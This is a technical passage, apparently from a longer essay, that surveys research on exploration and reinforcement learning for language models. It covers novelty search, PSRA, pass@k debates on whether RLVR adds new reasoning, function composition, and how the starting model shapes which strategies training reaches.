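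Novelty search goes further and ignores the goal. Lehman and Stanley described the method in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), which scores each candidate by the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours found so far. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where heading straight for the exit leads into dead ends. Selecting for closeness to the exit creates a valley, because the robot has to move away from the exit before it can reach it. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and selection for closeness in 3 of 40.

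Novelty search works when a short description, such as a robot's final position, captures how behaviours differ. It is harder to tell when two mathematical solutions differ in a way that matters. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related method for language models, Uniqueness-Aware RL, which gives more weight to correct answers that use a rare strategy. Unlike novelty search, it requires the answer to be correct.

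Other exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Ecoffet and colleagues, who introduced Go-Explore in 2019, pointed out that such a bonus runs out as states become familiar, and by then the agent may have forgotten how to return to a promising place. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by restoring the saved game state, and explores from there with random actions. Afterwards, a policy learns to reproduce the best routes reliably. A temporary drop in reward on the way to a place doesn't matter, because the archive keeps the place anyway. On Montezuma's Revenge, the method averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best.

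Trainers cannot restore most physical robots to a saved state, but they can easily do this with a language model that only writes text, because they can have it continue any half-finished answer many times, as VinePPO does. It is harder to decide which half-finished answers to keep.

Evolution strategies search in parameter space and can smooth out a valley by averaging the return over random disturbances to the weights. Suppose that along one weight the return has a peak of height 1 at position 0 and a peak of height 2 at position 3, each with a width of 0.5. Halfway between them the return is nearly zero. Averaging over disturbances with a standard deviation of 1.5 widens both peaks to about 1.6, and they merge into one hill that rises from the lower peak towards the higher. In a real network the disturbances affect every weight, so noise large enough to smooth out one valley may ruin the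 rest of the network's behaviour. The comparison with GRPO on Qwen3-4B didn't test this, because it found no valley between the two solutions.

Demonstrations avoid much of the search by showing the learner a good strategy directly. They can also start a policy beyond a valley. In the two-habit example, moving p from 0.20 to 0.25 is enough. Two recent methods use demonstrations in reinforcement learning for language models. LUFFY mixes expert solutions with the model's own answers, and BREAD has the model continue from partial expert solutions.

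### Asking the model for another strategy

A model may have already learned a strategy that it rarely uses. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) identified such strategies from a model's hidden states in algorithmic tasks such as sorting. They suggest using these strategies to guide exploration but leave that to future work.

Cui and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea, in which the trainer just tells the model how to approach a problem. They grouped a base model's solutions by their hidden states and found seven candidate strategies. They kept the five that an instruction could reliably bring about:

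- breaking the problem into steps
- setting up equations
- applying a known formula
- working backwards from the answer
- changing one condition to see how the solution would change

On each problem, the model's own answers mostly followed a single strategy. When every answer in a first group was wrong, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more problems than trying again with the usual strategy or with no instruction. But the researchers identified the best alternative from its results on the same problem, so the comparison gives an upper limit on what switching could achieve.

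Their training method, Problem-Strategy Rollout Allocation (PSRA), has to choose without that information. For each problem, the model writes two answers under each of the five instructions and two without any. The method then allocates an average of ten more answers per problem, favouring instructions likely to produce both right and wrong answers. It scores each answer against others written under the same instruction.

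The final model has to manage without instructions, so PSRA also uses the guided answers to train the unguided policy. It weights each answer by

w = p(answer without the instruction) / p(answer with the instruction),

and keeps w between 1/2 and 2. The lower limit matters a great deal. Without any limits, the weights would on average reproduce the ordinary gradient of the unguided policy, which is tiny when that policy almost never succeeds. Suppose a correct answer is a thousand times less probable without the instruction. Its exact weight would be 0.001, and the limit raises it to 0.5. The update then resembles supervised training on the model's own successes. A further term in the objective keeps the model responsive to the instructions.

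The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on mathematics problems and allowed each method 22 answers per problem. The table shows average scores for the largest model on mathematics and on three tests of other reasoning and knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.9% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 34.6% | 37.4% |
| LUFFY | 35.0% | 39.5% |
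| BREAD | 34.9% | 39.1% |
| Five general instructions | 34.9% | 40.3% |
| PSRA | 36.9% | 40.7% |

The researchers also collected new problems on which all 16 of the base model's answers were wrong. The model solved 26% of them without instructions after training with PSRA, and 17% after training with GRPO. The base model would have solved some of these problems with more attempts. For example, a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 16 times in a row 72% of the time, and then has a 28% chance of at least one success in the next 16 attempts. The gap between the two methods is more informative than either figure because both were tested on the same problems.

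The version in the general instructions row tests whether the particular strategies matter by replacing the five discovered ones with generic advice, such as making a plan or comparing several approaches. It solved 19% of the initially failed problems, so most of the advantage on those problems seems to depend on the choice of strategies. But on the other tests, generic advice achieved nearly the whole gain over GRPO.

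PSRA also beat GRPO on mathematics with the two smaller models, by 0.9 and 1.7 points. The study lists only one training seed, and some of its other results are erratic. For example, the average mathematics score was lower with two strategies (34.6%) than with one (35.3%). Differences of less than a point, including those between GRPO and the two methods that use demonstrations, are therefore weak evidence.

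PSRA addresses groups of answers that are all wrong, which are a sign of a plateau. An instruction makes a rare strategy common enough to earn some reward, and training then makes the strategy more likely without the instruction. Testing whether PSRA can also cross a valley would require a strategy that scores worse than the usual one at first and overtakes it only with practice. PSRA might do badly on such a test. It scores answers within each instruction and never directly compares the average rewards of two strategies, so it could strengthen a poor strategy as readily as a promising one.

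## Whether reinforcement learning takes reasoning models beyond what they already sample

PSRA helped a model solve problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row, but the base model would have solved some of them with more attempts. Most claims that RLVR teaches a language model something new are open to the same doubt. RLVR may only make the model give good answers more often when it already gave them occasionally, which researchers call sharpening, or it may produce skills that the base model lacks. Deciding between these views requires a definition of having a skill.

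### What pass@k measures

Most studies use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Whether a strategy is "already in the base model" depends on k, the number of samples drawn. A strategy that succeeds once in 1,000 samples has a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1000 of about 63%, and is practically certain to succeed at least once in 10,000 samples. A language model gives every token some probability, so with enough samples it would eventually write any answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, but argue that comparing base and RL-trained models is still meaningful at practical values of k, such as 128 or 1,024.

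To reduce noise, they sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k that contain a correct answer. With one correct answer among 256, the estimate is 50% at k = 128 and 100% at k = 256. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve. At the right-hand end of a curve, a problem therefore counts as either fully solved or unsolved, and a single lucky answer can decide which.

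A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, so the curves of two models can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.02, and training changes the probability to 0.6 for one and 0.001 for the other. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 61%. The trained model reaches 99% at k = 4,096.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, along with GRPO-trained versions released by another group. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

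Answers on AIME, an American competition with 30 problems in each year's set, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of 64%. The researchers therefore removed problems that looked easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. This means many of the base model's rare successes are sound solutions rather than lucky guesses, though the AIME check covers very few problems.

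They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Training with GRPO | Training problems | New Omni-MATH problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
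| 300 steps | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

After 450 steps, pass@256 on the new problems is 5.2 points lower than the base model's, a difference of about 43 problems. After 150 steps the loss is under a point, and on MATH500 the trained model is slightly ahead. Of the six algorithms compared, three finished slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500. The loss in these runs is clear only after longer training, although Yue and colleagues write that base models overtook trained ones on every benchmark.

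The trained models solved few problems that their starting models had not. Given many attempts, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a group of programming problems, another trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is

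exp(−average log probability per token),

so a low value means that a model finds a text predictable. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers from each model. To the base model, the trained model's answers were about as predictable as the more predictable of its own.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, even apart from the small sample, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 raises the perplexity by only 0.7%. If that token begins the decisive step, the base model almost never takes the step, despite the small effect on perplexity.

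Distillation trains a small model to imitate the written solutions of a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, stayed well above its base model along the whole curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas the RLVR methods they tested did not.

### Lost ability or lost diversity

A lower pass@k could mean that a model can no longer solve a problem, or only that it has stopped sampling the approach that works. Yue and colleagues tested the second explanation by raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which evens out the token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They conclude that reduced entropy explains only part of the loss.

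That test can't rule out lost diversity, because a higher temperature adds randomness to every token, including tokens where randomness only causes mistakes. It may also add too little randomness to the choices that matter. Suppose an approach requires the model to pick the less likely of two tokens, and the trained model picks it once in a million times at a temperature of 0.6. At 0.9, the temperature that matched the entropies on one benchmark, the model picks it about once in 10,000 times, still too rarely to show up in a few hundred samples.

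The sampling settings can also hide an approach completely. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If training raises the most likely token from 90% to 96%, the sampler drops every alternative. An approach that needs one of those alternatives is then never sampled, however large k is in pass@k, even though the model can still give it a 4% chance.

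A more direct test would be to start the trained model's answer with the first few lines of a correct base-model solution and let it finish. If it succeeds as often as the base model does from the same lines, it has kept the ability to solve the problem and has only become less likely to start that way.

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) measured diversity more directly. They sampled 256 answers to each problem, grouped answers that shared many short sequences of characters, and counted the groups. The table shows the average number of distinct correct and incorrect answers per problem for models with 1.5 billion weights. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

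| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| Supervised | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 |

The number of distinct incorrect answers fell partly because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers to group. The fall in distinct correct answers is more informative, because it happened while reinforcement learning made correct answers more common. But the groups reflect wording, so two phrasings of one method can count as two answers, and a short new idea inside familiar text may not count as a separate answer.

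The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The supervised models imitated solutions by DeepSeek-R1, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own attempts, and Matsutani and colleagues did not match the training problems between the two groups. Learning from a stronger model may explain much of the increase in distinct correct answers.

The same issue affects ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project whose paper's title claims that such training "expands reasoning boundaries". Matsutani and colleagues point out that ProRL started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Comparing its final model with the original Qwen model would therefore credit reinforcement learning with any gains from distillation, so the fair comparison is with the distilled model. In the table, reinforcement learning after supervised training left the number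 of distinct correct solutions unchanged on AIME 2024 and halved it on AIME 2025. That doesn't settle whether such training lets a model solve more problems, because a model can write fewer distinct solutions per problem and still solve more of them.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used the same mathematics data for supervised training and GRPO, and identified which attention heads contributed to reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Attention heads are the components that carry information between tokens. Supervised training brought many new heads into use, and most of them stayed in use. GRPO brought in relatively few, and some dropped out again as the reward fluctuated. The researchers take this as a sign that GRPO mainly reuses existing pathways. However, the number of heads is a poor measure of novelty, since a small change could connect two skills that the model had never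 used together.

### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can make such a connection. They wrote 25 functions that transform text, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the definitions and wrote worked solutions. The researchers then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to memorise what each function did.

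In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and had to predict the output of nested functions, such as func_16(func_15(x)). The researchers split the functions into two sets, trained on combinations from one set and tested on combinations from the other. They compared GRPO with repeated rounds of supervised training on the model's own correct answers.

| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
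|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Supervised training on two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on two functions | 64% | 27% |

The second stage of training never used more than two functions at once, yet accuracy on problems with four nested functions rose from 1% to about 15% with GRPO. Memorised answers can't explain this, because the test used different functions and deeper nesting.

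The model's mistakes changed too. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the model's answers to problems with three functions. Before the second stage, the model ignored the nesting altogether in more than half of its failures. After GRPO on problems with two functions, it never failed this way, and its most common mistake was applying a single function wrongly.

Part of the skill of combining text functions carried over to the number game Countdown. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the basics of both text functions and Countdown, and it solved 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. GRPO on single text functions raised this to about 20%, and GRPO on a mixture of single and paired functions raised it to 35%. A model that had learned to combine text functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. The training therefore seems to have taught a fairly general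 skill of combining steps, which helps only when the model knows the steps.

The pass@k curves also differ from those of Yue and colleagues. As k grew, the trained model's lead over its starting model shrank on problems with one or two functions, but on problems with five it grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed new skills because the base models were already good at the test problems when given enough attempts.

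The trained model's lead can grow with k even if the starting model already had the skill. If the starting model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the trained model once in 25, the lead grows from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 90 at k = 1,024, then disappears by k = 100,000. The curves show that the starting model very rarely solved these problems and that GRPO made success much more common, which is a large practical gain in ability whether or not the skill is new.

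### Improving the single steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain the ability to solve long problems just by becoming more reliable at each step. If the steps are independent, as in the twenty-choice task, the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. In a five-step problem, raising the chance per step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate from 0.24% to about 17%.

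They tested this with four artificial systems of algebra. One system combines triples of letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting from A = 0 and starting again after Z, so combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion weights on single operations only, for 100 steps of GRPO, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

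Of the problems that the base models failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and these averaged about 60%. Wang and colleagues treat the 128 failures as a sign that the ability was missing, though they acknowledge when setting their threshold that a success rate of up to about 2.3% is compatible with that result. At a success rate of 0.24%, which they use as an example, a model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. The base models might therefore have solved some of these problems with more attempts.

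The results with text functions show that reliable steps are not always enough. Training with GRPO on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If the steps were independent, accuracy on problems combining two functions would have been about 81%, but it stayed below 25%. The model also had to learn how to combine the functions.

Combining operations may be more familiar to a language model in the algebra task than in the text task. A chain of algebraic operations resembles ordinary arithmetic, which a language model has seen worked through many times. The text functions had unfamiliar names, and the model's first stage of training used them only one at a time, which may have taught it to answer after a single function. Neither study tested this explanation. A test could add a few examples of nested functions to the first stage and then train on single functions only.

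Training the Llama and Gemma models on single steps improved weaker operations but made some that the base model had mastered less reliable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which rewards a higher average even if some skills get worse. They similarly explain the falling pass@k that Yue and colleagues found, suggesting that training pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards failure.

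### The decisions behind the gain

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed how a base model writes its answers and measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning each change reproduced. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The first test used power sampling, which sharpens the base model's distribution directly. It draws whole answers with probability proportional to p⁴, where p is the probability that the base model gives the answer. This raised accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after GRPO, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. The sampler also left more answers unfinished, so a better sampler or a longer limit might give larger gains.

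This result counts against the simplest version of sharpening, in which the model's probable answers just become more probable. It doesn't refute the version that Yue and colleagues defend, because raising probabilities to the fourth power favours probable answers whether or not they are right, while RLVR uses the reward to favour right ones. If a wrong solution is three times as probable as a right one, power sampling raises that ratio to 81.

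The main experiment combined the two models by having both predict each next token from the text so far. When they agreed on the most likely token, the procedure sampled from the base model as usual. When they disagreed, it used the trained model's most likely token. The models disagreed on about 4% of tokens, and using the trained model's choice for those tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

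Every combined answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so Zhang and colleagues tested how much that word contributes alone.

| How the base model writes | Pass@1 on AIME |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.0% |
| Begins with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Begins with "Alright" and uses its own favourite token where the models differ | 14.7% |
| Uses the trained model's token where the models differ | 18.4% |
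| Writes "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5% |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.3% |

One word recovers about 35% of the gain. At least that part seems to draw on ability the base model already had, since a single word contains no mathematics. The later choices add another 5.2 points. The trained model writes "Wait" 5.7 times per answer and the base model only 0.3 times, but using the word more often did not reproduce the effect of those later choices. Inserting it by a fixed rule often interrupted reasoning that was going well.

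The 4% of a combined answer that the paper's title calls "a few decisions" is about 250 tokens. At each of those places the base model prefers another token, so it gives the trained model's choice a probability of at most one half. Its chance of making all 250 choices by itself is at most about 1 in 10^75. Most of the choices probably don't matter, because three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers changed ordinary wording, and many other texts could express the same solution. But with a probability this small, it means little that a base model could in principle have written a particular long answer.

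The combined procedure also provides evidence about lost diversity. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer, with the trained model chosen 92% of the time, solved only 61.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0 points, but its lead over the base model might be zero. A larger model with 8 billion weights showed the same pattern.

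The trained model's choices therefore remain useful for problems it seldom solves alone, provided that the base model supplies variety. This is better explained by a loss of diversity than by a loss of ability. Zhang and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because the two models combined generate text differently from either one alone. They also don't claim that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model.

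### Learning from new attempts

Theory helps explain how repeated sharpening could still take a model beyond what it already samples. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a route through a network of points. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, each point is an arrangement of the blocks and each connection is a legal move. The model reads a start and a target, then writes the route one point at a time. The researchers assume that its choice of the next point depends only on the target and the current point.

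Under this assumption, the best supervised solution copies the frequencies in the training routes:

P(next = k | target t, current m) = N(t, m, k) / Σ_j N(t, m, j),

where N(t, m, k) counts how often a training route to t goes from m to k. If ten routes to D pass through B and seven of them continue to C, the model continues to C 70% of the time. If no route to D passes through B, the training does not determine what the model does there. This is true even if other routes show that B leads to C and that C leads to D.

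Wang and colleagues then prove that with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise, the policy-gradient loss equals the supervised loss on the valid routes the model has just sampled. Reinforcement learning has an advantage in this setting because the model, as it improves, finds valid routes that were missing from the original training set and then trains on them.

By the theorem, supervised training on correct answers would itself be a plain policy gradient if the model sampled new answers for every update. The gap between 15% and 64% in the comparison of GRPO and supervised training on text functions must therefore come from some other difference between the two methods, such as how often the model sampled new answers or the negative weight that GRPO gives to wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences.

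Both sides of the dispute can be partly right. Each update strengthens only what the current model has sampled, but the current model keeps changing. Suppose a solution needs five discoveries, each with a 1% chance once the earlier ones are in place. The original model makes all five in about one attempt out of 10 billion. A model that masters each discovery before looking for the next needs only about 100 attempts to find each one. Every stage is sharpening, but the final model can reach a solution that the original would almost never have sampled. This works only if each discovery earns some reward by itself.

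The same paper reports that policy gradients reduce the diversity of routes throughout training, even after the model answers every training problem correctly. Penalizing movement away from the base model preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy. The penalty's effects may differ in large models, since Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The planning experiments were small, with a single-layer network and only 100 points in the main graph of routes.

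The other experiments used larger models, but all were open models with at most 32 billion weights. Yue and colleagues leave open whether scaling up RLVR could eventually take a model past its base model. All these results come from particular models and training methods, and they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do in frontier systems.

### Composition without a valley

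Learning to combine functions would count as crossing a valley only if a model that had partly learned to combine them earned less than one that didn't combine them. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the starting model already solved some, but fewer than a quarter, of the problems with two functions. A wrong answer earned nothing, whether the model had ignored the nesting or tried to follow it. So each improvement in combining two functions raised the return from the start of training.

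That training included no problems with three or more functions, so these had no effect on the return GRPO was optimizing. The model got better at them as a by-product of getting better at easier ones. The same is true of the algebra problems with several operations. In both cases the researchers supplied tasks on which the model could already earn reward, much like the easier stars given to the model that had started with zero successes.

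The text functions would be a better test of valley crossing if the reward gave partial credit. Suppose an answer earned 0.3 for the result of the inner function alone and 1 for the full result. A model that reliably gives the inner result earns 0.3. If it instead tries to combine the functions, succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise gets nothing, it averages 0.2. Training would at first discourage combining, even though a model that succeeds 64% of the time would average 0.64.

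As with self-correction, testing for a valley would then require training two models, one that starts out combining functions badly and one that already combines them well. It would also require measuring the return along the routes between the two strategies.

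## Path dependence in which behaviours training reaches

Training on the same reward can also produce two different results when no valley separates them. The outcome may depend on the starting model, on chance during training, or on the order of tasks and rewards. All three are called path dependence, but each requires a different experiment to isolate.

| Possible cause | What differs between runs | What stays the same |
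|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretraining or earlier fine-tuning | Reward, tasks, their order, algorithm |
| Chance | Random seed | Starting weights, reward, tasks, their order |
| Order | Sequence of tasks or rewards | Starting weights, the full set of tasks and rewards, amount of training |

Tests of the starting model or the order also need several seeds for each condition, because with one run each, chance alone could explain any difference. Suppose 7 of 10 runs from one starting model end with a particular strategy, and 3 of 10 runs from another do. If the starting model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 18% of the time.

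Biologists make similar distinctions. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes outcomes that depend on the preceding state from cases where the same state leads to different outcomes. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* adds that history can mean the order of past conditions, the order of past mutations, or both. According to *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, history matters little if every mutation has the same effect whatever came before it. In the two-habit example, the value of each habit depends on the other, so a temporary bonus that pushed p past 0.222 would change where training ends.

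### Two strategies that always succeed

Chance can decide which strategy training reaches even when the strategies earn the same reward. Suppose a policy chooses strategy A with probability p and strategy B otherwise, where p depends on θ as in the lever machine, and both strategies always earn a reward of 1. The expected return is 1 at every θ, so the landscape is flat.

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. Its plain version uses the raw reward as the advantage, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain. With step size η, drawing A changes θ by η(1 − p), and drawing B changes it by −ηp. The expected change is

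p × η(1 − p) − (1 − p) × ηp = 0.

But every draw changes θ. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.5, drawing A raises p to 0.5125, which makes A slightly more likely next time. The parameter θ therefore wanders at random, and its typical step shrinks as one strategy takes over, from 0.05 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99.

By a random-walk approximation, the policy takes about 24,000 draws on average to reach a 99% probability of choosing one of the two strategies. From there it is about as likely to reach 99.99% as to return to 50%, and it takes about a million more draws on average to do either. Someone inspecting the policy during that time might conclude that the reward favoured the strategy it uses.

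Genetic drift works in much the same way. If two gene variants are equally fit, the share q of one of them changes randomly each generation, with mean zero and variance q(1 − q)/N in a population of N asexual organisms. Eventually one variant disappears, and each variant's chance of surviving equals its initial share. A softmax policy never quite loses a strategy, but its changes shrink far more near the extremes than those from drift. Compared with their size at a share of 50%, typical changes at 99% are about 20% as large for drift and less than 1% as large for the policy's p.

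Subtracting a baseline removes the effect in this example, because the average return is 1 and every advantage becomes zero. GRPO likewise gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer is right. The policy wanders again if both strategies succeed only half the time, because some answers then get a positive advantage by luck. Larger batches reduce this wandering because the luck averages out.

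The starting model can also favour one of two equally rewarded strategies without any effect of chance. Suppose strategy A starts with a probability of 60%, B has 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to answers that always fail. The exact policy gradient then raises A's parameter twice as fast as B's. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the more common of two such strategies gains on the other.

### What the starting model decides

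A behaviour is hard to trace back to pretraining when the pretraining data are secret or poorly documented. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion weights, on mathematical documents and up to three collections of solved problems. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are short programs in two recognisably different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose, so the researchers could see which collection an answer resembled. They then trained the models with PPO on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

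A small model pretrained on all three collections wrote only TinyGSM-style programs by the end of its first pass through the problems. Most of its accuracy gain came at the same time. Other mixtures also led to one dominant style, but not always the same one.

Two small models were trained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, one with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 and the other with eight. Before reinforcement learning, the first model produced 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and the second had a similar mix. Reinforcement learning shifted the first model to the TinyGSM style and the second to the OpenMathInstruct1 style, even though the second model's TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. The second model also ended with lower accuracy than the first. So neither the initial frequency of a style nor its initial accuracy reliably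 predicts which style becomes dominant.

The second result is puzzling if the styles behave like fixed strategies. If a softmax policy chooses between two strategies with probabilities π₁ and π₂ and fixed accuracies r₁ and r₂, exact gradient ascent changes the log-odds of the first over the second at the rate 2π₁π₂(r₁ − r₂). The more accurate strategy therefore always gains, however rare it is, and a few answers in other styles could delay this but not reverse it.

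One possible explanation is that accuracy was measured on test problems, while the reward came from the GSM8K training problems. OpenMathInstruct1 consists of solutions generated from the training problems of GSM8K and another collection. A model trained on it eight times may have memorised some of those answers, and so earn more reward in that style during training than its test accuracy suggests. Practice could also have improved one style faster than the other, or the result could be due to chance. One could test these explanations by measuring each style's accuracy on the training problems and repeating the runs from both pretrained models.

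Model size also affected which style training favoured. A billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections settled on prose, even though prose was its rarest style at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM. In a small model, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some prose answers with little change in pass@1.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the most successful approach to win. They treat answering as two steps, in which the model picks a reasoning pattern r for question q and then writes an answer. The success rate is

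Σ_r π(r|q) × P(correct | r, q).

The paper shows that, in a simplified model of this process, training can find the pattern with the highest success rate. It also tests the idea on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. To measure a pattern's success rate, the researchers gave a language model the opening of an answer that already followed the pattern and let it finish. After RLVR, the language models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rates of individual patterns sometimes hardly changed.

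Even if training always leads to the best pattern eventually, the outcome of a run of limited length can still depend on the starting model, because a better pattern that starts out rare spreads slowly. Chen and colleagues find that models that reason well at the start converge quickly, while weaker ones go through a long, slow stage, which supervised training on good enough data can shorten.

### A few examples before reinforcement learning

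Supervised training before RLVR can change how a model reasons as well as how fast it learns. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of its original final answer. The causal importance of the reasoning is

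(1/T) × Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. A value of zero means the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. A second measure, sufficiency, is the share of cases in which another language model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, rewarding only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Tasks that scored high on either measure before training tended to score high on it afterwards, with correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. These correlations could reflect the tasks themselves, since some may require written reasoning both before and after training.

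A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the same tasks and changing the starting model. The researchers chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Before RLVR, they trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, but not on the answers. The table gives approximate values at the end of RLVR.

| Examples of reasoning | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
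|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

A handful of examples changed which behaviour training reached under the same reward, which is good evidence that the starting model matters. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. The model without examples had therefore stopped at a solution with a lower reward than others the same network could learn. A valley or a plateau could have kept it there, and these measurements can't distinguish the two.

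On many tasks, however, the reward does not encourage a model to use its reasoning. Where both measures ended low, models trained to answer directly did about as well as models trained to reason first. Yu and colleagues then added one of the measures to the reward, without using expert examples. Both measures generally rose while accuracy stayed about the same, so the original model could reach that kind of reasoning once the reward favoured it.

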